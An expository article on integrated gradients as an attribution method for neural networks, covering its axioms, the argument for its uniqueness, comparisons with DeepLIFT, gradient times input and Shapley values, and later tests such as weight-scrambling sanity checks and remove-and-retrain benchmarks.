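The gradient satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity, because it measures the function's slope only at a single point. DeepLIFT deals with saturation by taking one large step from the baseline to the input, but this violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted both properties, which one can get by taking many short steps instead.

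With m equal steps along the straight line from x' to x, adding up the contributions of feature i gives

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (∂F/∂xᵢ at x' + (k/m)(x − x')).

As m grows, the average on the right approaches the integral in the definition of integrated gradients. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. Each term is an ordinary gradient, so the chain rule holds. The steps cover the whole path from the baseline to x, so the attributions include earlier changes in the output even if the function is flat near x.

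The method also satisfies four further axioms from the paper:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'). The authors considered this clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums from a customer's credit record. It follows from the gradient theorem.
- Dummy: if F does not depend on a feature, that feature gets zero. This complements sensitivity, which concerns features that do make a difference. The partial derivative for such a feature is zero everywhere, and so is its average.
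- Linearity: the attributions for aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂. If a developer averages the scores of two networks, the explanation of the average should be the average of the explanations. Derivatives and integrals both have this property.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. Features with the same role should get the same credit. On the straight line, two such features have equal values at every moment, so swapping them leaves each point where it is. Their partial derivatives are therefore equal all along the line, and both features travel the same distance.

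Implementation invariance holds because the formula depends only on the function's gradients. Software can still violate it when the path runs along a kink, where the gradient is undefined and the integral therefore does not exist. For example, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a program that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 gives all the credit to x₂ with the first formula and to x₁ with the second.

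The 2017 paper argues that completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this argument works for monotone paths, including the straight line, but not for every method. On a monotone path, a feature with the same value at both ends stays constant, so it receives zero attribution and the feature that changed receives the whole difference. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* explicitly includes in its proof the extra premise that unchanged features receive zero, and calls it missingness.

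Without the premise, the implication fails. A rule that always attributes the whole change in output to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature nothing even when only the second has changed. A path that turns back can also fail. Let F = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), so that only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path runs from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 until the last segment, where only x₂ changes. The attributions therefore add up to the correct total of 1, but x₂ gets all of it and x₁ gets 0.

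### The argument that the method is unique

Integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged. Their argument for it had two steps, and researchers later found errors in both.

The first step uses Friedman's theorem from cost sharing. In the paper's version, path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.

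The second step selects the straight line from all possible paths. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls it the simplest path one can define and states a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The proof takes a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. If the path is not straight, one feature must at some point be ahead of another. Say x₁ is ahead of x₂ while both go from a to b. The proof then uses a function that equals (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a) during this stretch and is constant on the rest of the path. The function is symmetric in the two features, so symmetry preservation requires equal attributions. But the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ − a, and the one with respect to x₂ is x₁ − a, which is larger as long as x₁ is ahead. The feature that lags behind therefore gets more credit, as x₂ did for the product x₁x₂ on the curve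 x₂ = x₁².

The theorem covers only methods that use a single path. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the original authors acknowledged that the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over many paths, meets the same conditions. The objection to it was the amount of computation, since nobody can go through every order of switching on 10,000 pixels. The argument for the straight line therefore rested partly on convenience.

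### What the method found in five kinds of network

Sundararajan and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to networks for photographs, retinal scans, questions, translation and molecules. They presented these applications as a proof of concept, and most of the evidence is individual examples.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan visualized integrated gradients for photographs and compared the results with visualizations of the gradient at the input multiplied by the pixel values. They judged by eye that integrated gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each image.

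The retinal network grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In the scan shown in the paper, the attributions concentrate on a few pixels that appear to be lesions, and they match lesions that a person can see. The edges of the lesions have positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, which the paper interprets as the network focusing on the boundary. Such a picture might help a specialist decide a borderline case. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgment can measure only plausibility. The match with visible lesions is evidence that the network and the method together produce a sensible picture, but the picture would look just as good if the method were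 responsible for part of the match.

The question classifier predicts what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The highlighted words mostly agreed with handwritten rules, such as "how many" for a number, and also suggested a new rule, "total number". In the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the attributions showed "charles" as a trigger for a yes/no answer. A person choosing explanations for their plausibility would be unlikely to pick that word. Anyone with access to the network can check whether it has this effect by replacing it with another name.

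In the translation network, the method attributed each word of the German output to words in the English input. For example, it attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

The chemistry networks take descriptions of atoms and pairs of atoms as input and predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The attributions can be read as percentages of the score only because they add up to it. For one molecule, pairs joined by a bond contributed 46 per cent, all other pairs contributed −3 per cent, and the atoms contributed the rest.

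The best evidence in the paper came from another chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, and one would expect a network to treat them differently. The authors examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each type of bond had to contribute identically. The attributions led to a definite claim about the network, which the authors confirmed without using attributions.

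### Should the implementation matter?

An implementation-invariant method exposed the implementation fault in the chemistry network because the fault changed the function the network computed. No method that satisfies implementation invariance can reveal a difference between two networks that give the same output for every input.

Some of these differences look important. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that do modular addition, which is addition around a clock face, and give the same answers with the same confidence. One stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule. Changing one stored answer need not affect the others, whereas changing the rule affects many answers at once. An explanation of how each system arrived at "3" should describe a table in one case and a rule in the other, but implementation invariance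 requires the same attributions for both.

Researchers often treat a method as unfaithful if it explains two models differently although the models make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes models with the same predictions reason in the same way. They state the assumption so that others can debate it, and leave open whether it is valid. The table and the rule are a counterexample.

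*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues that finite experiments can certify some claims about mechanism but not others. Whether they can certify a claim depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false.

This objection shows that a good explanation may depend on the implementation, but not that DeepLIFT or LRP depends on it in a useful way. P and Q differ in where they subtract 1, and it is hard to see what difference in reasoning would justify attributing −0.5 to x₂ in one and −1 in the other. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* describes a more extreme case, in which added neurons carry signals from the disconnected parts of an image but cancel each other out, so the network still computes the same function. One version of LRP, which follows only the positive contributions,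 moved almost all the attribution to regions that cannot affect the output. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the axiom on the grounds that, without it, attributions may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that nobody had yet shown whether two newer versions of LRP, made for the networks behind language models, still have the flaw.

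Defenders of rule-based methods can answer that these methods depend on a network's structure by design, because they explain how signals pass through its layers. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes them this way but also treats the dependence as a problem. It proposes rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it, for example where one linear operation directly follows another. So even researchers who use these methods do not want every difference in structure to affect the explanation.

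Anyone who gives up implementation invariance therefore faces the difficult task of deciding which differences between implementations should count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. Recording every step of the computation would avoid the choice, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that such a record, although always available, is rarely concise or illuminating. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* requires the investigator to specify which parts of the implementation may change.

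The axiom is reasonable for measuring how much each input feature contributed to the output, which is what integrated gradients was designed to do. Sundararajan and colleagues said that they had not addressed the logic a network uses. Attributions to input features are the wrong tool for predicting what will happen when a developer edits the network, because that requires knowing about its mechanism.

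Researchers have since extended integrated gradients to neurons inside the network. Lundstrom and colleagues describe conductance, a 2018 method that measures how much of each feature's attribution flows through a given neuron. The flows through all the neurons in a layer add up to the feature's integrated gradient. Equivalent networks give the same total but can divide it differently, because they can have different neurons.

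## Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Shapley values compared with integrated gradients

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. A short calculation shows why the methods most closely related to integrated gradients give different explanations.

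Take F = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 1:

- Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative at the input by the value of the feature. The partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², which gives (2, 1).
- Integrated gradients averages the same partial derivatives along the line (t, t), where they equal 2t² and t². This gives (2/3, 1/3).
- Shapley-Shubik switches on one whole feature at a time. The output stays at 0 until both are on, so the later feature gets 1 in each order, and the average over the two orders is (1/2, 1/2).

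Gradient times input gives attributions that sum to 3, although the output changed by only 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik attributions both sum to exactly 1, but the square affects only how integrated gradients divides the total. DeepLIFT's attributions for this function depend on how the network computes the product.

### Gradient times input and networks without biases

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) recount in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers first used gradient times input to make attribution maps look sharper. They argue that the multiplication also changes what the attributions measure. Suppose two investments x₁ and x₂ grow to a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and someone put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient (1.05, 10) shows where to put the next dollar. Multiplying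 by the amounts gives (105,000, 10,000), which shows how much each investment contributed to the final capital and reverses the ranking.

For a linear model like this one, gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a much larger class of models in which the two are equal or differ only by a constant factor. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ, so F(αx) = αᵏF(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α gives

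(∂F/∂xᵢ at αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · (∂F/∂xᵢ at x).

The points αx, for α from 0 to 1, form the straight line from the zero baseline to x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ over that range is 1/k, so

IGᵢ = (1/k) · xᵢ · (∂F/∂xᵢ at x).

The function x₁²x₂ has k = 3, and dividing (2, 1) by 3 does give (2/3, 1/3).

The case k = 1 matters most for neural networks. A unit in a network usually adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum before it applies the ReLU. Without biases, doubling the input doubles every weighted sum in the first layer. ReLU preserves the doubling, and so does pooling, which replaces a group of values with their maximum or mean, so the output doubles too. A ReLU network without biases therefore has k = 1, and gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

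The equality holds because these networks cannot saturate along that line. As the input grows from zero to x, every weighted sum keeps its sign, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output levelled off only because of the two constants. Removing the biases thus changes the network to suit gradient times input, which remains unreliable for ordinary networks.

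To measure how this change affects accuracy, Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct label is among the five with the highest scores. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and numerically computed integrated gradients.

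| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. Hesse and colleagues needed about 128 gradients per image for the approximation to converge, whereas the exact formula needs only one, which makes the attributions fast enough to compute at every step of training. They describe the loss of accuracy from removing biases as marginal. It was largest for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three models, whose error rate rose from 7.4 to 8.9 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. They advise others to check first whether their own model can do without biases.

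Lowering the contrast of the photographs sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but didn't change the accuracy of the version without biases, because scaling an image multiplies all its scores by the same factor. However, a network without biases must output zero for the zero input, and the formula allows no other baseline. Features with values near zero tend to get little credit, even when their low values matter. The result also doesn't apply to networks with units such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

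Ancona and colleagues prove that a version of layer-wise relevance propagation called ε-LRP also reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks, provided that biases receive part of the attribution. The two equivalent networks P and Q then both get (3, −1), with the remaining −1 assigned to the bias. The different attributions reported in 2017 arise when only the features receive attribution.

### DeepLIFT as a product of average slopes

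The ratios that DeepLIFT gave for the networks P and Q come from its Rescale rule. If z is a unit's weighted sum for the input, z' its weighted sum for the baseline, and f the function that the unit applies, the rule replaces the slope f′(z) with

(f(z) − f(z')) / (z − z'),

which is the average slope of f between z' and z. For a ReLU with z' = −1 and z = 3, this is 3/4, because the unit is flat for a quarter of the way and has slope 1 for the rest. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT is otherwise an ordinary gradient calculation. One multiplies the weights and average slopes along every route from a feature to the output, adds up the routes, and multiplies the sum by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Existing software for gradients can therefore compute DeepLIFT once someone replaces the slope of each unit.

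For a single unit, F = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same attributions. The weighted sum changes from z' to z at a constant rate along the straight line, so the average of f′ over the line equals the average slope used by the Rescale rule. Both methods then attribute (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · wᵢ times this average to feature i. By linearity, they also agree on any weighted sum of such units, and therefore on every network with one hidden layer and a linear output.

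With more layers, integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes, while DeepLIFT multiplies their averages. In network Q, for example, the product of the slopes between x₁ and the output averages 1/2 along the line, but the Rescale rule multiplies 2/3 by 1, giving 2/3. The methods can also differ because the weighted sums in deeper layers need not change at a constant rate along the line.

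*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as a layer-by-layer integrated gradients. The two methods are equal only within a layer, because applying integrated gradients one layer at a time differs from applying it to the whole network. Sarpong and Commey note that the methods converge when the steps are small. If one cuts the line from the baseline to the input into many short pieces, applies DeepLIFT to each and adds the results, every average slope approaches an ordinary slope, and the chain rule holds again.

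Ancona and colleagues tested how much the difference matters in practice on networks for handwritten digits, small colour images, photographs and film reviews. At each group size tested, from one feature to about 80 per cent of them, they set 100 random groups of features to zero and compared the sum of each group's attributions with the actual change in the output. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results on most of the networks, which suggests that DeepLIFT is a good and much faster approximation of integrated gradients. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave the same result because the network was nearly linear, so each word contributed regardless of its context. DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients best on simple models like this one.

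It failed on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and controls what it remembers with gates. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, and that number also depends on the input. The Rescale rule covers units with one input, and Ancona and colleagues left the derivatives of multiplications unchanged. They illustrate the problem with

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

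At the input (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both factors equal 1 and the output is 1. The average slope of the ReLU that receives x₁ is 1/2, so x₁ gets 2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1, where the last factor is the value of the other ReLU. Likewise, x₂ gets 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. The attributions add up to 2 rather than 1, so DeepLIFT violates completeness, which its designers intended it to satisfy. Integrated gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4. The attention layers of language models also multiply signals that depend on the input, so the same double counting can occur there if the software treats those multiplications this way.

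### Dividing a product by its exponents

The difference between integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik is clearest for a monomial, a product of powers such as x₁²x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the rule for integrated gradients by calculating the integral, but it also follows from the formula of Hesse and colleagues. Let T = x₁^m₁ · x₂^m₂ · … · xₙ^mₙ, and let M be the sum of the exponents. Multiplying the input by α multiplies T by αᴹ, so k = M. The derivative of xᵢ^mᵢ is mᵢxᵢ^(mᵢ−1), and multiplying by xᵢ restores the lost power, so xᵢ · ∂T/∂xᵢ = mᵢT. Therefore

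IGᵢ = (mᵢ/M) · T.

Shapley-Shubik attributions don't depend on the exponents. With a zero baseline, T stays at zero until the last of its features is switched on, and that feature is credited with all of T. If T contains s features, each is last in 1/s of the orders, so each has an attribution of T/s. For a non-zero baseline, both rules hold with xᵢ − x'ᵢ in place of xᵢ.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the contrast with the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2). The output is 2¹⁰¹, a product of 101 twos, 100 of which come from x₁. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, while Shapley-Shubik attributes half to each feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and the proportional one equitable.

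That judgement depends on the scale used to record each feature. Suppose a developer stores u = x₁¹⁰⁰ instead of x₁ and adjusts the model to match, so that the output becomes ux₂. Integrated gradients now gives each feature half of the attribution, although the new model computes the same output from the same information. Affine scale invariance allows this because it covers only changes of unit and zero point. Shapley-Shubik gives the same result for both versions because it evaluates the model only with each feature at its input or baseline value. The difference matters for data with more than one customary scale, such as sound levels, which people measure in pressure or in decibels.

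The two methods agree whenever all the features in a product have the same exponent. They therefore agree on every function that is linear in each feature separately, because such a function is a sum of products in which every exponent is 1. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use the example of a "study room" score,

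3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book,

where each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. When all three objects are present, the score is 5. Both methods attribute 3 + 2/3 to the book and 2/3 each to the desk and the lamp.

### Taylor expansions

Monomials matter beyond such examples because a smooth function can be expressed as a sum of them through a Taylor expansion. Expanding F around the baseline splits F(x) − F(x') into terms with one feature, which Deng and colleagues call independent effects, and terms with several features, which they call interaction effects. They rewrite fourteen attribution methods as rules for distributing these terms among the features. The following table shows how four of the methods distribute a term T when the baseline is zero. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output falls.

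| Method | Share of feature i in T | Shares for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | mᵢT | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | (mᵢ/M)T | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik | T/s | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | T | 1 and 1 | 2 |

Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input differently, as keeping only the linear terms in an expansion of F. This is correct if one expands F around the input, where the method takes its gradient. Around the zero baseline, x₁²x₂ has no linear terms, but the method still returns (2, 1).

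They propose three requirements for a faithful method: it should cover nearly all the terms, give no part of a term to features outside it, and distribute each term exactly once. Gradient times input omits the higher-order terms, and occlusion counts each interaction once for every feature in it. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT meet all three, although for DeepLIFT the result again applies to one layer at a time. The requirements therefore rule out some methods but don't determine whether a feature's share of a term should depend on its exponent.

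Deng and colleagues suggest that dividing each term equally among its features may suit images better, because integrated gradients tends to favour bright pixels. This can happen when a function has several terms, although the exponents alone do not imply it. Take F = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂², which treats the two features alike, at the input (2, 1). The terms equal 4 and 2. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 8/3 + 2/3 = 10/3 and x₂ a share of 4/3 + 4/3 = 8/3, because the larger term has the higher power of the brighter pixel. Shapley-Shubik gives each pixel 3.

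The Taylor account has limits for real networks. ReLU has a kink, so Deng and colleagues replace it with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this step for integrated gradients by proving that the smoothed network's attributions approach the original's as the curve approaches ReLU, unless the straight line from the baseline to the input runs along kinks. But the Taylor series of softplus around zero converges only within a limited distance, which shrinks as the curve gets closer to ReLU. For a distant baseline, such as a black image, the terms may not add up to the output.

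Deng and colleagues tested their formulas on handwritten digits with quadratic models and a small sigmoid network, using only terms up to second order. The predicted attributions differed from the actual ones by at most 2.69 per cent. But they made the baseline by adding random noise to the input, so the test does not show how accurate such a short expansion is when the baseline is a black image.

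### The Shapley value as an integral along a diagonal

One can also calculate the Shapley-Shubik attributions as an integral along a straight line, as the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972. Imagine switching each feature i to its input value with probability tᵢ, independently of the others, and leaving it at its baseline value otherwise. Let G(t₁, …, tₙ) be the expected output. Owen called this function the multilinear extension, because it is linear in each probability separately. The Shapley-Shubik attribution is

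∫₀¹ (∂G/∂tᵢ at (t, …, t)) dt,

which is integrated gradients applied to G on the line from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1).

The proof has two steps. First, when every probability is 0 or 1, G equals F with the corresponding features switched on. Shapley-Shubik uses only these values, so it gives the same result for G as for F. Second, Shapley-Shubik and integrated gradients agree on G because G is linear in each probability. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the output is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, so G is t₁t₂, without the square, and each feature gets half.

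Suppose the input is a photograph and the baseline is black. Halfway along its line, integrated gradients feeds the network the whole photograph at half brightness. Shapley-Shubik, halfway along the diagonal, instead averages over pictures in which each pixel is equally likely to be black or at its full brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that these mixtures could produce artifacts, because they may look like nothing in the training data. They also pointed out that even one random order requires one network evaluation per feature.

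These comparisons assume a single baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe two other ways to handle absent features in Shapley-value methods. One fills them in with values from a distribution of baselines, and the other averages the output over all cases that match the present features. The two generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated, so software that reports "Shapley values" may not be computing the Shapley-Shubik attributions in this section.

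### The smaller of two numbers

Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example in which integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik differ. Let F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the line (t, 3t), where x₁ is always smaller. Only changes in x₁ affect the output, so the attributions are (1, 0). Shapley-Shubik gives (1/2, 1/2), because the output stays at 0 until both features have been switched from their baseline values to their input values. They conceded that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

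Both results are reasonable, but they are useful for different questions. Someone with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. The attribution (1, 0) reflects that the frame limits production, since another frame would allow a second bicycle and another pair of wheels would not. But the bicycle also needs wheels, so (1/2, 1/2) is better for showing which parts were needed. Integrated gradients can show that the wheels were needed if the user chooses the baseline (1, 0), a frame without wheels. Only x₂ then changes, so it gets all the credit.

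DeepLIFT can produce either result, depending on the rule. If a network computes the minimum as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the Rescale rule gives (1, 0). The RevealCancel rule groups the positive and negative contributions to each unit separately and averages over the two orders of adding the groups. This amounts to Shapley-Shubik with two participants and gives (1/2, 1/2).

A stronger objection to integrated gradients is that its attributions can change abruptly when the two numbers are close. It gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99), so all the credit moves to the other feature although the output falls by only 0.01. Shapley-Shubik moves only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495). Its weakness is that it still gives x₂ half the credit when x₂ is a million, even though almost all of that amount is unnecessary.

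No pair of attributions can match the effect of every possible removal in this example. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting both to zero also lowers it by 1. Attributions that matched the two individual effects would add up to 2, which is more than the combined effect. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared match the effect of removing every possible group of features only when the model behaves linearly.

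## Tests with scrambled models, retraining and human readers, from 2018

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because they saw no experiment that could separate a fault in the method from a fault in the network. In 2018 other researchers began to test integrated gradients against controls, such as a network with scrambled weights or a random ranking of the pixels. An explanation that contains information about a trained network should differ clearly from the explanation for a scrambled network and from a random ranking.

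### Scrambling the weights

A network's learning is held in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers makes its outputs meaningless, and an explanation of those outputs should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scrambled the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the layers nearest the output down to those nearest the image, and recomputed the attributions at each stage. They also scrambled one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact, and ran the same tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

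They compared the attributions before and after scrambling in four ways:

- Rank correlation of the signed attributions, which is 1 if the pixels keep the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
- Rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two pictures.
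- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The other three measures still showed a resemblance to the original maps, and the resemblance was also visible by eye. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling.

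In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95 per cent of the training images right and did no better than chance on new ones. The signs of the attributions changed, but the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation. They concluded that the plain gradient passes their tests and guided backpropagation fails them, but they did not put integrated gradients in either group.

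### Why the image stays visible

Much of the attribution map's appearance comes from the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ), which does not depend on the network. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are. So for a white digit on a black background, every network, trained or scrambled, produces a map that is blank outside the digit.

Suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 0.1 and 1. Their average gradients along the line are 4, 2 and −3 in the trained network and −1, −3 and 2 in the scrambled one. The attributions are (0, 0.2, −3) and (0, −0.3, 2). The last two attributions change sign, but a picture of the absolute values shows a black pixel, a faint one and a bright one in both cases.

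Adebayo and colleagues checked this by keeping an image fixed and multiplying it by random numbers instead of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was empty. The same happens in a linear model with random weights, because its attributions wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) form a noisy copy of the image. (The paper mistakenly prints half this amount, which would violate completeness.) The architecture can also contribute. Image networks slide the same small filter across the whole image, and in a one-layer network of this kind, even a random filter produced maps that resembled an edge detector's output.

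Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of the input-minus-baseline factor by removing it, leaving only the average gradient. Without the factor, the similarity index between original and scrambled maps on an Inception network was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer onward.

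On BERT, a language model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, the explanations changed completely whether or not the factor was included. The resemblance is mainly a problem with pictures. An embedding has no visible shape that could show through, and users add up the attributions of all the numbers in a word's embedding to get one score per word, so positive and negative values cancel out.

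Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare their maps with and without the factor. Dropping it for good would mean giving up completeness.

### The dispute over the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already replied to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their note showed maps for digits as the network was scrambled, with the sum of the raw attributions printed under each map. Because of completeness, this sum changes with the network's output even when the map looks almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which discards the sum. They acknowledged this loss but argued that it does not affect how people perceive the map.

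The two positions are compatible because one concerns the numbers and the other concerns what a viewer sees. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients fails the test when attributions are unsigned but passes when they are signed. It also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights.

The test results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contained two objects, and one network learned to name the first object while another learned to name the second. Gradient maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Even guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. When an image contains a single object, a trained and a scrambled network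 may produce similar maps because there is only one thing to highlight.

Passing the test would not prove much either. If a method used the weights only to seed a random number generator, its output would change completely with every scrambling but explain nothing. The test supports the narrower, practical conclusion that looking at an unsigned heatmap is not a reliable way to judge whether a network has learned something sensible.

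### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels with the highest attributions carry the information a network needs. In their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new networks indicated a better ranking.

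Simpler tests delete pixels and run the original network on the altered images. Retraining answers the objection that accuracy in these tests may fall because the images look unfamiliar. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90 per cent of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than a loss of information.

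The table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, on a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs. SmoothGrad makes 15 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their attributions. The methods in the last two rows use the same noisy copies, but one averages the squares of the attributions and the other takes their variance.

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
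|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 64.54% | 82.90% |
| Integrated gradients, mean of squares | 14.93% | 27.81% |
| Integrated gradients, variance | 16.43% | 25.15% |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. This was also true on ImageNet, where accuracy was 68.20 per cent after removing the top-ranked pixels and 63.53 per cent after random removal. Plain averaging made the ranking worse, but the two versions based on squares and variance ranked pixels far better than chance.

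The sign of the attributions explains a small part of this. Ranking pixels by signed value puts those with strongly negative attributions at the bottom, so they stay in the image even though evidence against a label is also informative. When Hooker and colleagues removed the sign by squaring the attributions, without averaging, integrated gradients did slightly better than random. Removing the sign helped here, although the sign was the part of the attributions that had changed when models were scrambled.

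Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest of the improvement, but they noticed that the two successful versions removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. This suggests that a map's score on the benchmark may depend partly on its shape. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Suppose every image contains two copies of one informative pixel, and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that copy. When it is removed, a new network learns from the other copy and is just as accurate, so the attribution scores poorly. A map that covers the whole object removes both copies, so accuracy falls and the map scores better.

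Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features can hide the effect of removing others, and that the retrained network is not the one whose output they explained. They measured accuracy at several levels of removal so that a sudden drop would reveal the redundancy.

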